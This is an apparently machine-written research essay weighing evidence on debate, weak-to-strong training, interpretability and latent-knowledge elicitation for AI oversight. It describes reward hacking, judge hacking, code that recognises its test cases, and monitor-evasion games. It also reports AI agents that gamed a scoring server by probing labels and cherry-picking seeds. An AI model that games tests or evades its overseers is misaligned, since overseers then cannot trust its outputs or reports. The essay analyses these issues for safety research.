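# Which research results would justify moving effort from debate and weak-to-strong training to interpretability or eliciting latent knowledge

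## Debate, weak-to-strong training, interpretability and latent knowledge

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems on tasks the supervisor cannot reliably check unaided. Its two best-tested methods are debate and weak-to-strong training. In debate, AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge. In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, in the hope that it will outperform the weaker model. Researchers also approach the same problem through interpretability, where they try to understand a model's internal workings, and through eliciting latent knowledge, where they try to get a model to report what it already represents as true. All four draw on the same researchers, computing time and money, so repeated bad results for debate or weak-to-strong training raise the question of whether those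 resources would be better used on the other two.

### Work that the supervisor cannot judge

Suppose a manager who cannot program asks an AI system for payroll software and receives forty thousand lines of code, which she has to approve or send back. The program passes every test that came with it, but only because a few lines recognise the test cases and return the expected figures. For real employees, it miscalculates overtime. The manager cannot tell this program from a sound one using anything she can see.

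In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) describe a larger version of the manager's problem, in which a future model writes a million lines of very complicated code and people cannot reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. Experts already face a milder form of this problem. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and that one OpenAI researcher has said he barely looks at raw code any more. They argue that the volume of AI code may overwhelm human review long before the code becomes too hard for an expert to follow. Approval from a manager who lacks the skill to check the code, or an engineer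 who lacks the time, tells us little about the code.

### Reward models

A careless approval does more harm when it becomes training data. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually shape its behaviour by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to score answers as people would. They use it for most of the scoring because, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), paying people to score every answer would cost too much.

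A reward model takes in a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and puts out a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). The people who supply its training data rarely give numbers themselves. In the simplest arrangement that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes, they look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns scores into a prediction of that choice:

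probability that people prefer *y* to *y′* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y′*)))

If the reward model gives one payroll program a score of 2 and another a score of 1, it predicts that people would choose the first about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit people's actual choices.

So the reward model learns what people prefer, which may differ from what is correct. The manager can compare two payroll programs by their screens and test results, but not by their overtime rules. A reward model trained on her choices will give high scores to tidy programs that pass their tests, even if they calculate overtime wrongly, and a model trained against that reward model will be rewarded for producing more of them. Learning to exploit systematic errors in the reward signal is usually called reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*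 (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives flattery, bragging and misleading the user as examples of behaviour that such signals wrongly reward. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) When the manager mistakenly approves a program, she lets one bad program through, but a reward model that has learned her mistake trains a system to keep writing bad programs that look good to her.

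### Debate and its comparison, consultancy

Debate is meant to repair the signal by giving the judge better material. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018. In most experiments, the experimenter takes a question with two possible answers and assigns one answer to each of two equally capable AI systems. For the payroll program, the question might be whether it computes overtime correctly. The debaters write arguments and reply to each other, often for three rounds. In a simultaneous debate, both write at once and see only the earlier rounds, while in a sequential debate the second speaker also sees the first speaker's latest argument. The judge, a person or a weaker model, reads the transcript and picks a winner.

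Debate is attractive because the judge no longer has to search for the problem herself. The debater arguing against the program can point to the lines that recognise the test cases, and the debater defending it must then give an innocent reason for them. The manager cannot read forty thousand lines, but she may be able to follow a dispute about six. Debate depends on disputes usually being narrowed in this way, and on the judge answering the narrower question correctly.

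Researchers use debate either to assess an existing answer or to train the debaters, with the judge's verdict as their reward. In the training set-up of Kenton and colleagues, a single model plays both a generator, which writes a solution, and a critic, which attacks it. The judge gives eight verdicts. If six favour the generator, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25, so one side's gain is the other's loss. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also treats debate as a way to produce reward labels, and compares it with having the judge evaluate an answer in isolation.

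Training by debate needs a truth advantage, meaning that when debaters are equally able, arguing for the true answer wins more often than arguing for a false one. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes the theoretical hope that both debaters tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning every state in which neither debater could do better by changing its own strategy alone. Without a truth advantage, the training rewards judge hacking, which is learning to win the judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of by being right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) singles out human judges' prior beliefs, intuitions and biases as weaknesses to exploit. A separate theoretical worry is the obfuscated argument, a false argument whose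 flaw neither debater can find with a realistic amount of computation.

Experimenters compare debate with consultancy to find out whether the opponent contributes anything. In consultancy, a single AI, the consultant, argues for an answer assigned by the experimenter, which is wrong half the time, and the judge may question the consultant before deciding. Kenton and colleagues intended this to imitate the worst case of training from human feedback, where the feedback doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy. The manager is in one when she asks the system that wrote her payroll program whether the overtime is right, and any objection has to come from her.

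Experimenters also record how well the judge does with no help. This is a stricter test of debate than the comparison with consultancy, because a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time may leave the judge worse off than with no help. Debate could then beat consultancy without improving on what the judge could have worked out alone.

### Weak-to-strong training

Weak-to-strong training tries to improve what a strong model learns from a fallible supervisor, without making the supervisor more reliable. The manager might mark a few thousand short programs as sound or faulty, making a fair number of mistakes. Developers would train a strong model on her marks and then ask it about the payroll program.

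The strong model could learn from this to predict her marks, mistakes included, and so approve any code that passes its tests. Or it could learn to tell sound code from faulty code better than she can. Burns and colleagues had reason to hope for the second outcome, because a model that can write complicated code should already have some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked. It would then not need to learn anything new about programming from the labels, only which of the many things it represents the supervisor wants it to report.

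Nobody can yet run this experiment with people supervising a superhuman model, so Burns and colleagues put a small model in the human's place. Their design involves three models:

- The teacher is a small model that the experimenters train on correct labels. It then labels a fresh set of examples, and gets some of them wrong.
- The student is a much larger model that the experimenters train on the teacher's labels.
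- The ceiling is the same large model trained on correct labels instead. Its score, the strong ceiling, stands for what the large model can do when nothing is wrong with its supervision.

The standard measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. It is the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closes:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of test questions right, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has closed 10 of the 20 percentage points between teacher and ceiling, so PGR is 0.5. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. PGR is negative when the student does worse than its teacher, so a student at 55% would score −0.25.

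Researchers can compute PGR only on problems that somebody can already mark, because its ceiling depends on correct labels. As a single number, it also does not show which of the teacher's errors the student has kept. The baseline can also differ between kinds of experiment. When Kenton and colleagues apply PGR to debate training, the bottom of their scale is a model trained on the judge's verdicts without any critic, and the top is a model whose answers an automatic checker marks against the reference solution. A PGR of 0.5 in their work therefore does not measure the same thing as a PGR of 0.5 in a weak-to-strong experiment.

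### Probes and the inside of the model

A debate judge sees only what the debaters write, while interpretability researchers look at what happens inside the model as it writes. A language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations, at each step of its computation. Methods that use activations are called white-box, and those that use only the text are called black-box.

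The simplest white-box tool is the probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. To build one for the manager's case, researchers would gather many short programs, some known to be correct and others known to be faulty, and record the model's activations as it says that each one is correct. They would then fit the weights so that the score separates the true assurances from the false ones. Afterwards they could run the probe while the model assures the manager that overtime is correct.

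A high score would mean that the activations resemble those recorded during false assurances. That is a reason to hold the program back, but it doesn't show where the fault is. Such a probe is one kind of lie detector, which is any white-box or black-box method for classifying whether a model believes what it has just asserted. Probes need little extra computation because the model computes its activations anyway, and this is part of their appeal to companies. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the probes that Google now runs on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

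Interpretability includes more than probing. A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations without showing how the model computes it or whether the model uses it. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to answer those further questions. In the payroll case, they would want to identify the internal features that led the model to write special code for the tests, and to check the finding by altering those features and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

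### Latent knowledge

Latent knowledge is what a model represents internally as true, whether or not its output states it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, popularized the term. The report describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system chooses its actions using a model that predicts what the vault's camera will show, and people approve plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some plans look good only because they involve tampering with the camera. To predict the footage correctly under such a plan, the model has to take the tampering into account. In that sense, it has latent knowledge of the tampering that the people watching the footage lack.

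The test suite plays the role of the camera here, since the manager relies on it to see whether the payroll program works. A model that correctly predicts both that the program will pass its tests and that real overtime payments will be wrong must somehow represent the difference between the two. Elicitation means getting a model to use or report what it already knows. In this case, the model would answer truthfully when the manager asks whether the tests pass for the right reason. A truthful "no" would be enough, even if she didn't understand the trick. It is hard to train a model to answer truthfully on questions where nobody can check it, because it might instead learn to say what a person would believe.

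Claims about what a model "believes" need a test. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, concede that the matter is hard to settle in general and accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes a fact. The model's input may clearly state the fact, as when a tool has just reported that the overtime calculation failed. The model may deny the fact under some pressure or incentive but state it reliably once the experimenters remove it. Or the model may have done well on training data that it could not have predicted without learning the fact.

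All three tests leave open the possibility that the model is simply ignorant. If it never noticed the overtime error, it has no hidden knowledge of the error to elicit, and even a perfect lie detector would not flag the faulty program before the manager approved it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes the same distinction between dishonesty, where a model asserts something contrary to its internal assessment, and incompetence, where the assessment itself is wrong. Debate may have an advantage here, because a critic rewarded for finding faults might look for the error and discover it.

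### A blurred line between the two pairs

Debate and weak-to-strong training both start from the supervisor's judgement. According to Ansh's *scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, debate strengthens the overseer, while weak-to-strong training tries to make the model generalise well from an overseer who stays weak. Ansh uses "scalable oversight" only for the first approach, though the term commonly covers both. Interpretability and the elicitation of latent knowledge aim instead to recover the model's own assessment, which might be right where the supervisor is wrong.

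The division is useful, but the two sides overlap. When weak-to-strong training works, it draws out something the student already knew, and Burns and colleagues present their design as a general way to study eliciting latent knowledge by experiment. Some weak-to-strong techniques also analyse the student's internals, as Ansh points out. Probes also face the weak-to-strong problem, because somebody has to label the examples they learn from. A probe trained on short programs that people could check has to generalise to a long program that they could not check.

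Debate may come to depend on interpretability as well. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wants assurance that debaters in training are not holding back good arguments to keep the training from reinforcing them, and strongly expects that this will take new white-box techniques. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post from the time of the first weak-to-strong experiments at OpenAI, proposes several ways to combine the methods. In one proposal, people judge a set of debates, and a strong model then learns by weak-to-strong training to extend their verdicts to new debates. The post also counts interpretability as a consistency check on a model's claims, alongside cross-examination and breaking a task into parts. A laboratory that took this advice would have models debate the manager's payroll program, train a reward model on her verdicts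 and run a probe on the debaters while they argued, so its spending would be hard to divide among the four research programmes.

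## What a finding must show before it justifies moving resources

However blurred the lines between the four programmes, a laboratory still has to decide what its next ten researchers will work on. Suppose it learns that debate has done badly in a careful experiment. To get from there to "put them on interpretability instead", it needs four premises:

1. The finding is real and robust. Other researchers would get it again, and it does not hang on one prompt or one model.
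2. The finding shows that the method fails, and not merely one implementation or one test of it.
3. The proposed destination does not fail for the same reason.
4. Extra effort at the destination achieves more than the same effort spent on repairing the method.

Any one of these can be false while the other three hold. Suppose an experiment found that judges who read debates about payroll programs did no better than chance. A bug in the scoring script that counted every verdict it could not read as a mistake would invalidate the finding. A genuine result of that kind might still be fatal to debate, and interpretability might still be the better investment, but this experiment would not have shown either. If the script works but the debaters had only fifty words each, too few to quote the lines of code in dispute, the result is real but reflects the word limit rather than debate itself.

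The reason for a failure matters as much as the fact of it. If debate failed because neither debater noticed the overtime error, there would be no lie to detect, and moving ten people to lie detection would leave the laboratory with the same problem. If debate failed because judges fall for confident speakers, a lie detector might escape the trouble. Even then the move could be a poor one. The interpretability team may be waiting for access to the internals of the newest models, in which case ten more people would wait with it, while at their old desks they could have made debate dependable for some narrower class of questions. (How many people to move once all four premises hold is a separate calculation.)

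### Five tests of a negative result

To judge whether a bad result is real and whether it condemns the method, we first need to know how many serious versions of the method the experimenters tried. Debate had two bad results in 2022. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people one written argument for each of two answers to a question about a long text, but this did not improve their accuracy. The obvious fix was to let the two sides answer each other, so in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group paid professional writers to add counter-arguments. Judges got about 72% of the questions right with the arguments and about 75% without them, but the difference was not significant.

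A year later, an overlapping group at New York University used the same source of questions but changed nearly everything else. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited most of their debaters from the university's debate team, withheld the story from the judge, and let the judge question both sides and decide when to stop. Judges reached 84% accuracy, against 74% with a single consultant. A laboratory that had closed its debate work in 2022 would have done so because of a result about short written exchanges. How hard the experimenters worked on each version also matters. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the debater, they found no difference between debate and consultancy, but they conceded that they might not have put enough work into its prompt.

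These studies also used different baselines, and an unfair baseline can mislead in either direction. The usual consultancy baseline can make debate look better than it is, so *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses a consultant who is never forced to argue for a falsehood. Carro and colleagues record what judges believe before the debate starts, to avoid crediting debate with knowledge the judges already had. A negative result can mislead if the baseline had help that a real supervisor would lack. The judges in the two-turn study could look at the passage for up to five minutes, with or without the arguments. The judges in the 2023 study could not see the passage, and in 91% of debates they began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Their 84% accuracy was therefore a large gain over no help as well as over consultancy.

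Training can also change a result. Neither a null result nor a good one from debaters not trained to win shows how debate would do as a source of reward. Michael and colleagues traced 46% of the judges' mistakes in human debates to the honest debater missing a point, which better debaters should do less often. In human consultancies, they traced 52% of mistakes to consultants hiding the relevant evidence, which better consultants should do more often. If they are right, training would widen debate's lead, but it would narrow it if training mainly teaches judge hacking. The same test applies to interpretability findings. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* warns that using interpretability techniques gives a model an incentive to obfuscate, most of all when developers train directly against the signal.

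A finding must also show how oversight changes as the supervised model pulls further ahead of its supervisor. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) set models of many different abilities against one another in four games, with one side overseeing and the other trying to get past it. They rated the players by Elo score, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead ordinarily means winning about ten games in eleven. On most question sets in the debate game, where the overseer is the judge, stronger judges did better and stronger debaters were no harder to judge. In a game about planting hidden flaws in code, the attackers gained more from extra ability than the overseers did. From the fitted curves, they calculated that oversight across a 400-point gap in general ability would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and 10.0% in the code game, with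 intermediate models supervising in stages where that helps. Both rates fall as the overseen system grows stronger.

A single experiment gives one point on such a curve. A method that scores poorly may still be worth fixing if its slope is favourable, and one that scores well may stop working as models become more capable if its slope is bad. Engels and colleagues also allow for a floor, a level of general ability below which a model cannot play the game at all and its score stays flat. A failure below the floor can't be used to estimate the slope above it.

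The hardest test to pass is replication on tasks without checkable answers. Every percentage above comes from questions whose answers the experimenters knew. Hiding a story from the judge only partly imitates the real problem, because the judge could answer if she had the text, whereas the manager with the payroll program lacks a skill. Parrish and colleagues left open the possibility that debate might help with highly technical tasks. As a partial substitute, researchers can pick questions whose answers arrive later, such as whether a program will fail in its first year of use. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* mentions another, in which researchers bar themselves from reading a model's output and show it only to a weaker model. Until somebody has run tests like these, we can only guess whether a method that fails on exam-style questions would also fail on other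 tasks.

### How far one result should move a belief

All the numbers in the following example are invented. A laboratory starts with a probability of 0.5 that debate can work, and then an experiment goes badly. If debate cannot work, the chance of such a result was 0.8. If debate can work, the chance was still 0.4, because a clumsy implementation often spoils a workable method. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that debate can work:

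(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.33

Now suppose the experimenters had tried several serious versions, chosen a fair baseline and trained the debaters, so that a workable method would have done this badly only one time in ten. Replacing 0.4 with 0.1 lowers the probability that the method works to 0.11. The chance of a bad result from a hopeless method is still 0.8. Only the chance of a bad result from a workable method has changed, and the five tests are ways to lower that chance.

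Three independent results of the weaker sort would shift the odds as much as the one strong result. Each halves the odds, from 1:1 to 1:2, 1:4 and then 1:8, which is again a probability of 0.11. But independence is hard to get. For example, the two-turn debate study reused the passages, questions and opening arguments of the single-turn study, so a flaw in that material would have undermined both.

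Selective reporting has the opposite effect. Suppose a workable method fails in one configuration out of ten, and a team tries ten unrelated configurations and publishes the worst result. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9^10, or 0.65. After the published failure, the probability that the method is workable is about 0.39, compared with 0.11 after a failure in a single, honestly reported trial. Trying ten configurations costs almost nothing when the subjects are language models. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested how much such choices matter by running 2,430 variants of an experiment on anchoring, the pull that an arbitrary number exerts on a later estimate. The models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse, depending on the model, the prompt, the treatment of outliers and similar choices. A researcher could have published any of these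 results, and could even have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

These figures concern only whether debate can work. They don't cover interpretability or eliciting latent knowledge, so none of them is the probability that a shift is justified.

### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind has made such a decision in public, although the work it cut back was itself interpretability research. Its interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers call these entries latents and hope that each one stands for a concept a person can recognise.

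In March 2025, team members Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained why the team was changing course. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check a dictionary against, so they asked whether sparse autoencoders could compete with ordinary tools at a job that people outside interpretability would want done. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A detector has to handle jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get a model past its safety training, including jailbreaks that weren't in the detector's own training data. The team expected a detector built on a few meaningful latents to handle new jailbreaks better than one that could use every number in the activations, because it would have less opportunity to fit accidental patterns.

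The baseline was an ordinary linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. The team trained the detectors on about 4,000 requests, then tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks held out of training. Some of the test requests only looked harmful, such as an instruction to list synonyms for the key words in a dangerous text. On this test set, the linear probe scored above 0.999 on AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one. A detector using a single autoencoder latent could not fit its training data. A detector using about twenty latents did well on requests like those in training but distinctly worse on the new ones, where the team had expected an advantage. The team also retrained the autoencoders on chat data, in case the originals suited the task badly, but this closed only about half the gap.

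Smith and colleagues called the result disheartening but said it was not enough by itself to make them change course. They did so because other results pointed the same way. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, had found in parallel that simple baselines could match sparse autoencoders on tasks where the autoencoders had first looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers admit that they wanted the autoencoders to do better, but the improvements kept disappearing when they searched hard for a strong baseline. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this study and Google DeepMind's, so the two are not fully independent. Other groups had reported failures at making models forget material and at steering their behaviour. The successes were few and mostly came from contrived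 settings.

So the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool. They had proved useful for inspecting data. For example, one latent showed that only the harmless training requests contained questions, an accidental difference that a linear probe might have relied on. The team moved its effort to other interpretability work: comparing versions of a model, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before they answer.

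The evidence was stronger for some of the decision's four premises than for others. Several groups had found the weakness, so it was probably real. It was less clear whether the method itself had failed, and Smith and colleagues said it was extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts, or their dictionaries may have missed the relevant ones. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect dictionary might not have produced better detectors in this test. He added that when a plain tool wins, the natural conclusion is that interpretability as a whole is less needed, and he counts a linear probe as a plain tool if it only classifies. That objection concerns where the effort should go. The linear probe had passed the test that sparse autoencoders failed, but the three lines of research that received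 the effort had not been tested this way.

Later evidence has mostly favoured the decision. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. Google DeepMind regrets having judged its autoencoders for so long by how closely they reproduced activations, a measure that could improve without anyone learning what the autoencoders were useful for.

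### Thresholds fixed in advance

The team's prediction about new jailbreaks failed, which made the result harder to explain away. A prediction that specifies a number and a date is even harder to explain away. *The Heilmeier Catechism*, eight questions that the American defence research agency DARPA uses to examine proposed projects, ends by asking what the mid-term and final "exams" for success will be. Vaccaro wants researchers to register the exact model version, the full prompts, the main outcome and a decision rule, such as the smallest effect that will count, before they collect data, and to disclose how many prompts they tried while preparing. AI research venues did not require preregistration when *Reproducibility* (2025) recommended it.

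*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering a test for a model that does not exist yet. Results that researchers reach by trying one analysis after another often fail to carry over to a different model, so testing on a future model can expose them. The registration has to name the eligible model families and the rule for choosing among new releases. This is also useful for oversight research because the next model will probably be more capable, so the test will add a point to the trend. In a hypothetical case, a debate team might announce that it will count debate as having failed if debaters trained from the next model in a named family raise judges' accuracy by less than five points over no help in each of three subjects. Five points is arbitrary, but the team would have chosen it before seeing any results.

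A fixed threshold can also be tied to a test that measures the wrong thing. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would score well on a benchmark full of them but miss strategic deception. It advises replacing a test that has stopped tracking the real goal, which is sensible but also lets teams escape an unwelcome result by changing the test. One safeguard would be to apply a revised test only to results that have not come in yet. Google DeepMind also sets a time limit. It aims to learn within two weeks whether an exploratory direction is working, and recommends extending that period at most once if nothing has turned up. Training debaters takes longer than probing activations, so a debate team would need a longer period, but it could still set the length beforehand.

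### The objection that the method is young

Defenders of debate or weak-to-strong training can respond to a bad result by arguing that early failures are weak evidence against a young method. The debate studies of 2022 support them, and so does the history of interpretability. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour needed more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words, with 64 channels in each. Recent work explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models that the researchers built to be easy to interpret. Every existing technique still scores zero on the field's strictest measures, so a funder who had required success on them would have closed the whole interpretability programme.

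In the invented example, a workable method is more likely to give a bad result when it is new. If that chance is 0.6 instead of 0.4, the failed experiment lowers the probability that the method is workable from 0.5 to only 0.43. A method's newness is therefore a reason to react less to a failure, but a weaker one as serious attempts to repair the method fail. Its defenders also need to name an error that the next version will fix, or they have given no reason to expect a better result. Michael and colleagues, for example, could point to particular mistakes by honest debaters that practice should remove.

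Google DeepMind accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and that some of the field should pursue it. But it argues that finding out which ideas are great is harder than persevering with one. Interpretability and eliciting latent knowledge are also young, so a laboratory that excuses their early failures must excuse debate's on the same terms.

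## Low recovery on reward modelling as a sign of failure

Weak-to-strong training has one well-known bad result, on reward modelling, the task where the method matters most. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues found that strong models trained on weak labels typically recovered about half of the performance gap on ordinary language tasks, but only about a tenth when predicting which ChatGPT answer people preferred. A laboratory has a fair case that weak-to-strong training fails if recovery on that task is still low after serious attempts to raise it. The 2023 figure alone does not justify moving researchers to other work, because later methods may have raised recovery.

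### Why reward models matter more than other students

When a student trained on weak labels learns to score answers, it becomes a reward model and passes its mistakes on to the system it trains, whereas a student that misclassifies some film reviews is just a mediocre classifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes reward hacking as a kind of distribution shift. The reward model learns from people's comparisons of one set of answers, but optimisation then produces answers with styles, lengths and loopholes that were rare in those comparisons, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

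High accuracy on random pairs gives little protection against this, as an invented example shows. Suppose one payroll program in a hundred cheats on its tests, and a reward model ranks honest programs perfectly but scores every cheat above all of them. The model is right on about 98% of random pairs, because only about 2% of pairs contain a cheat. If a developer generates 100 programs and keeps the one with the highest score, they keep a cheat whenever the batch contains one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. With 500 programs, the probability is over 99%.

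Burns and colleagues measured how often the student agreed with people about pairs of answers it had not seen. They left for later work this last step, testing whether such a reward model would stay accurate when another system trained against it. So the low recovery they found was on the easier part of the job.

### The 2023 result

The models came from the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained, which means they had learned only to predict text. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. There were three kinds of task: 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, converted to two-way choices; chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move; and the private comparison data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

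The simplest method, called naive, simply trains the student on the teacher's labels. On the language tasks, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half of the gap. In chess, recovery was close to zero with the smallest teachers and could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but it fell as the student grew. On the ChatGPT comparisons, recovery was usually around 10% and almost never above 20%, even when teacher and student were fairly close in size.

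Recovery may have been low partly because students copied their teachers' mistakes. They must have copied some, since they agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on the ChatGPT comparisons often rose and then fell before training had finished one pass through the data. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, a student that simply fits weak labels should copy its teacher perfectly, giving a PGR of zero.

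The researchers tried several remedies. On the language tasks, the best was a confidence loss, an extra term in the training objective that rewards the student for being sure of its own answer even when the teacher's label contradicts it. This reduces some of the pressure to copy the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. For reward modelling, the most useful remedy was generative finetuning. Before seeing any weak labels, the student was trained to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations and all the candidate answers, good and bad, without learning which ones people had preferred. The researchers hoped this would make the relevant concepts more prominent inside the model. It raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even though they gave the ceiling model the same extra training.

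That would put recovery at around 20–30%. It reached 30–40% only when training also stopped at the point where the student did best on the correct labels. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" calls this cheating, because the method is supposed to work where nobody has correct labels. The paper's best-known result for reward modelling pairs a GPT-2-level teacher with a student at about the level of GPT-3.5, so it doesn't involve the largest model tested. Bootstrapping, in which a small model teaches a slightly larger one, which then teaches a larger one still, helped in chess but made no difference in reward modelling.

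Burns and colleagues listed as an open question why students recover less of the performance gap on reward modelling than on language tasks. Part of the reason may be that in preference data, whichever answer the rater chose counts as correct. The ceiling model, a strong model trained directly on those choices, can learn the raters' habits, such as a liking for a certain length or tone, while a student trained on weak labels can learn them only through its teacher's labels. Some of the ceiling model's lead may come from these habits, and failing to recover that part would be little evidence about whether the student can judge answers. But if the raters make mistakes like the manager's, the ceiling model learns those too, and a student that recovers 100% of the gap will share them.

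### Recovery after an automated search

By April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, working with Anthropic, had returned to the problem with newer models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters, as the student. They trained on two public collections of chat preferences and tested on held-out examples from these and from two other collections. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods by hand: training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, eliciting answers from the student without labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the teacher. The best method reached a PGR of 0.23.

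So recovery stayed low when the company, model family and dataset changed, at least for methods that people had tuned for a week. The team then gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent started from a different vague suggestion, ran its own experiments and shared its findings with the others. After five days and 800 hours of agent time, which cost about $18,000, the best PGR was 0.97.

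Several of the successful methods are simple. One, which scored 0.68, trains the student for two passes on the half of the examples the teacher is most confident about, then for three more passes on all the examples at half the learning rate. Researchers could have tried this in 2023, which suggests that some of the earlier failure came from trying too few methods.

A more elaborate method scored 0.93, and it matters here because it borrows a tool from research on latent knowledge. It works in five steps:

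1. The student reads each pair of answers in both orders, and the method records its activations. It then fits a probe to them without using any labels. The probe looks for a direction in the activations along which the student's judgement is confident and consistent, so that if A beats B in one order, A still beats B when they swap places.
2. Such a probe can split the pairs into two groups but can't tell which group means "A is better". The weak labels settle this: the method picks the reading that agrees with the teacher on most examples.
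3. Where probe and teacher agree about a pair, the pair gets a high weight, based on whichever of them is more confident. Where they disagree, at least one must be wrong, and the pair gets a very low weight. The student then trains for one pass on a sample drawn by these weights, still with the teacher's labels.
4. The method makes small random changes to some of the student's parameters and moves in the directions that make its predictions more confident and more consistent across the two orders, checking on 200 unlabelled training examples at a time.
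5. It repeats all this from 16 random starting points and averages the predictions, leaving out the most extreme.

The teacher still supplies the labels, which also determine what the probe's direction means, but much of the improvement comes from checking which labels fit the student's own internal representations. A laboratory could count this result as a success for either weak-to-strong training or white-box elicitation, so it gives little reason to close one team in favour of the other.

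The PGR of 0.97 may be too high, because the agents could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into a validation set, meaning data for choosing among methods. Some agents tried many random seeds, kept the best, and built the next generation of models on it. If a single method's PGR varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 100 runs would be about 0.25 above the average by luck alone. Other agents changed one prediction at a time and watched the score to work out the correct label. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team detected and disqualified entries that gamed the set-up, but this doesn't remove the milder advantage of choosing methods by their test scores.

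Tests on other tasks are better evidence. The team took two of the methods found on chat preferences and used them to judge whether solutions to maths and programming problems were right, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The best one reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about twice the hand-tuned result. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code, because it relies on the student's untrained guesses, which are much poorer there. Luck on one test set is unlikely to explain 0.94 on a different task. But a method that loses half its recovery when the subject changes is a poor choice for the manager's forty thousand lines.

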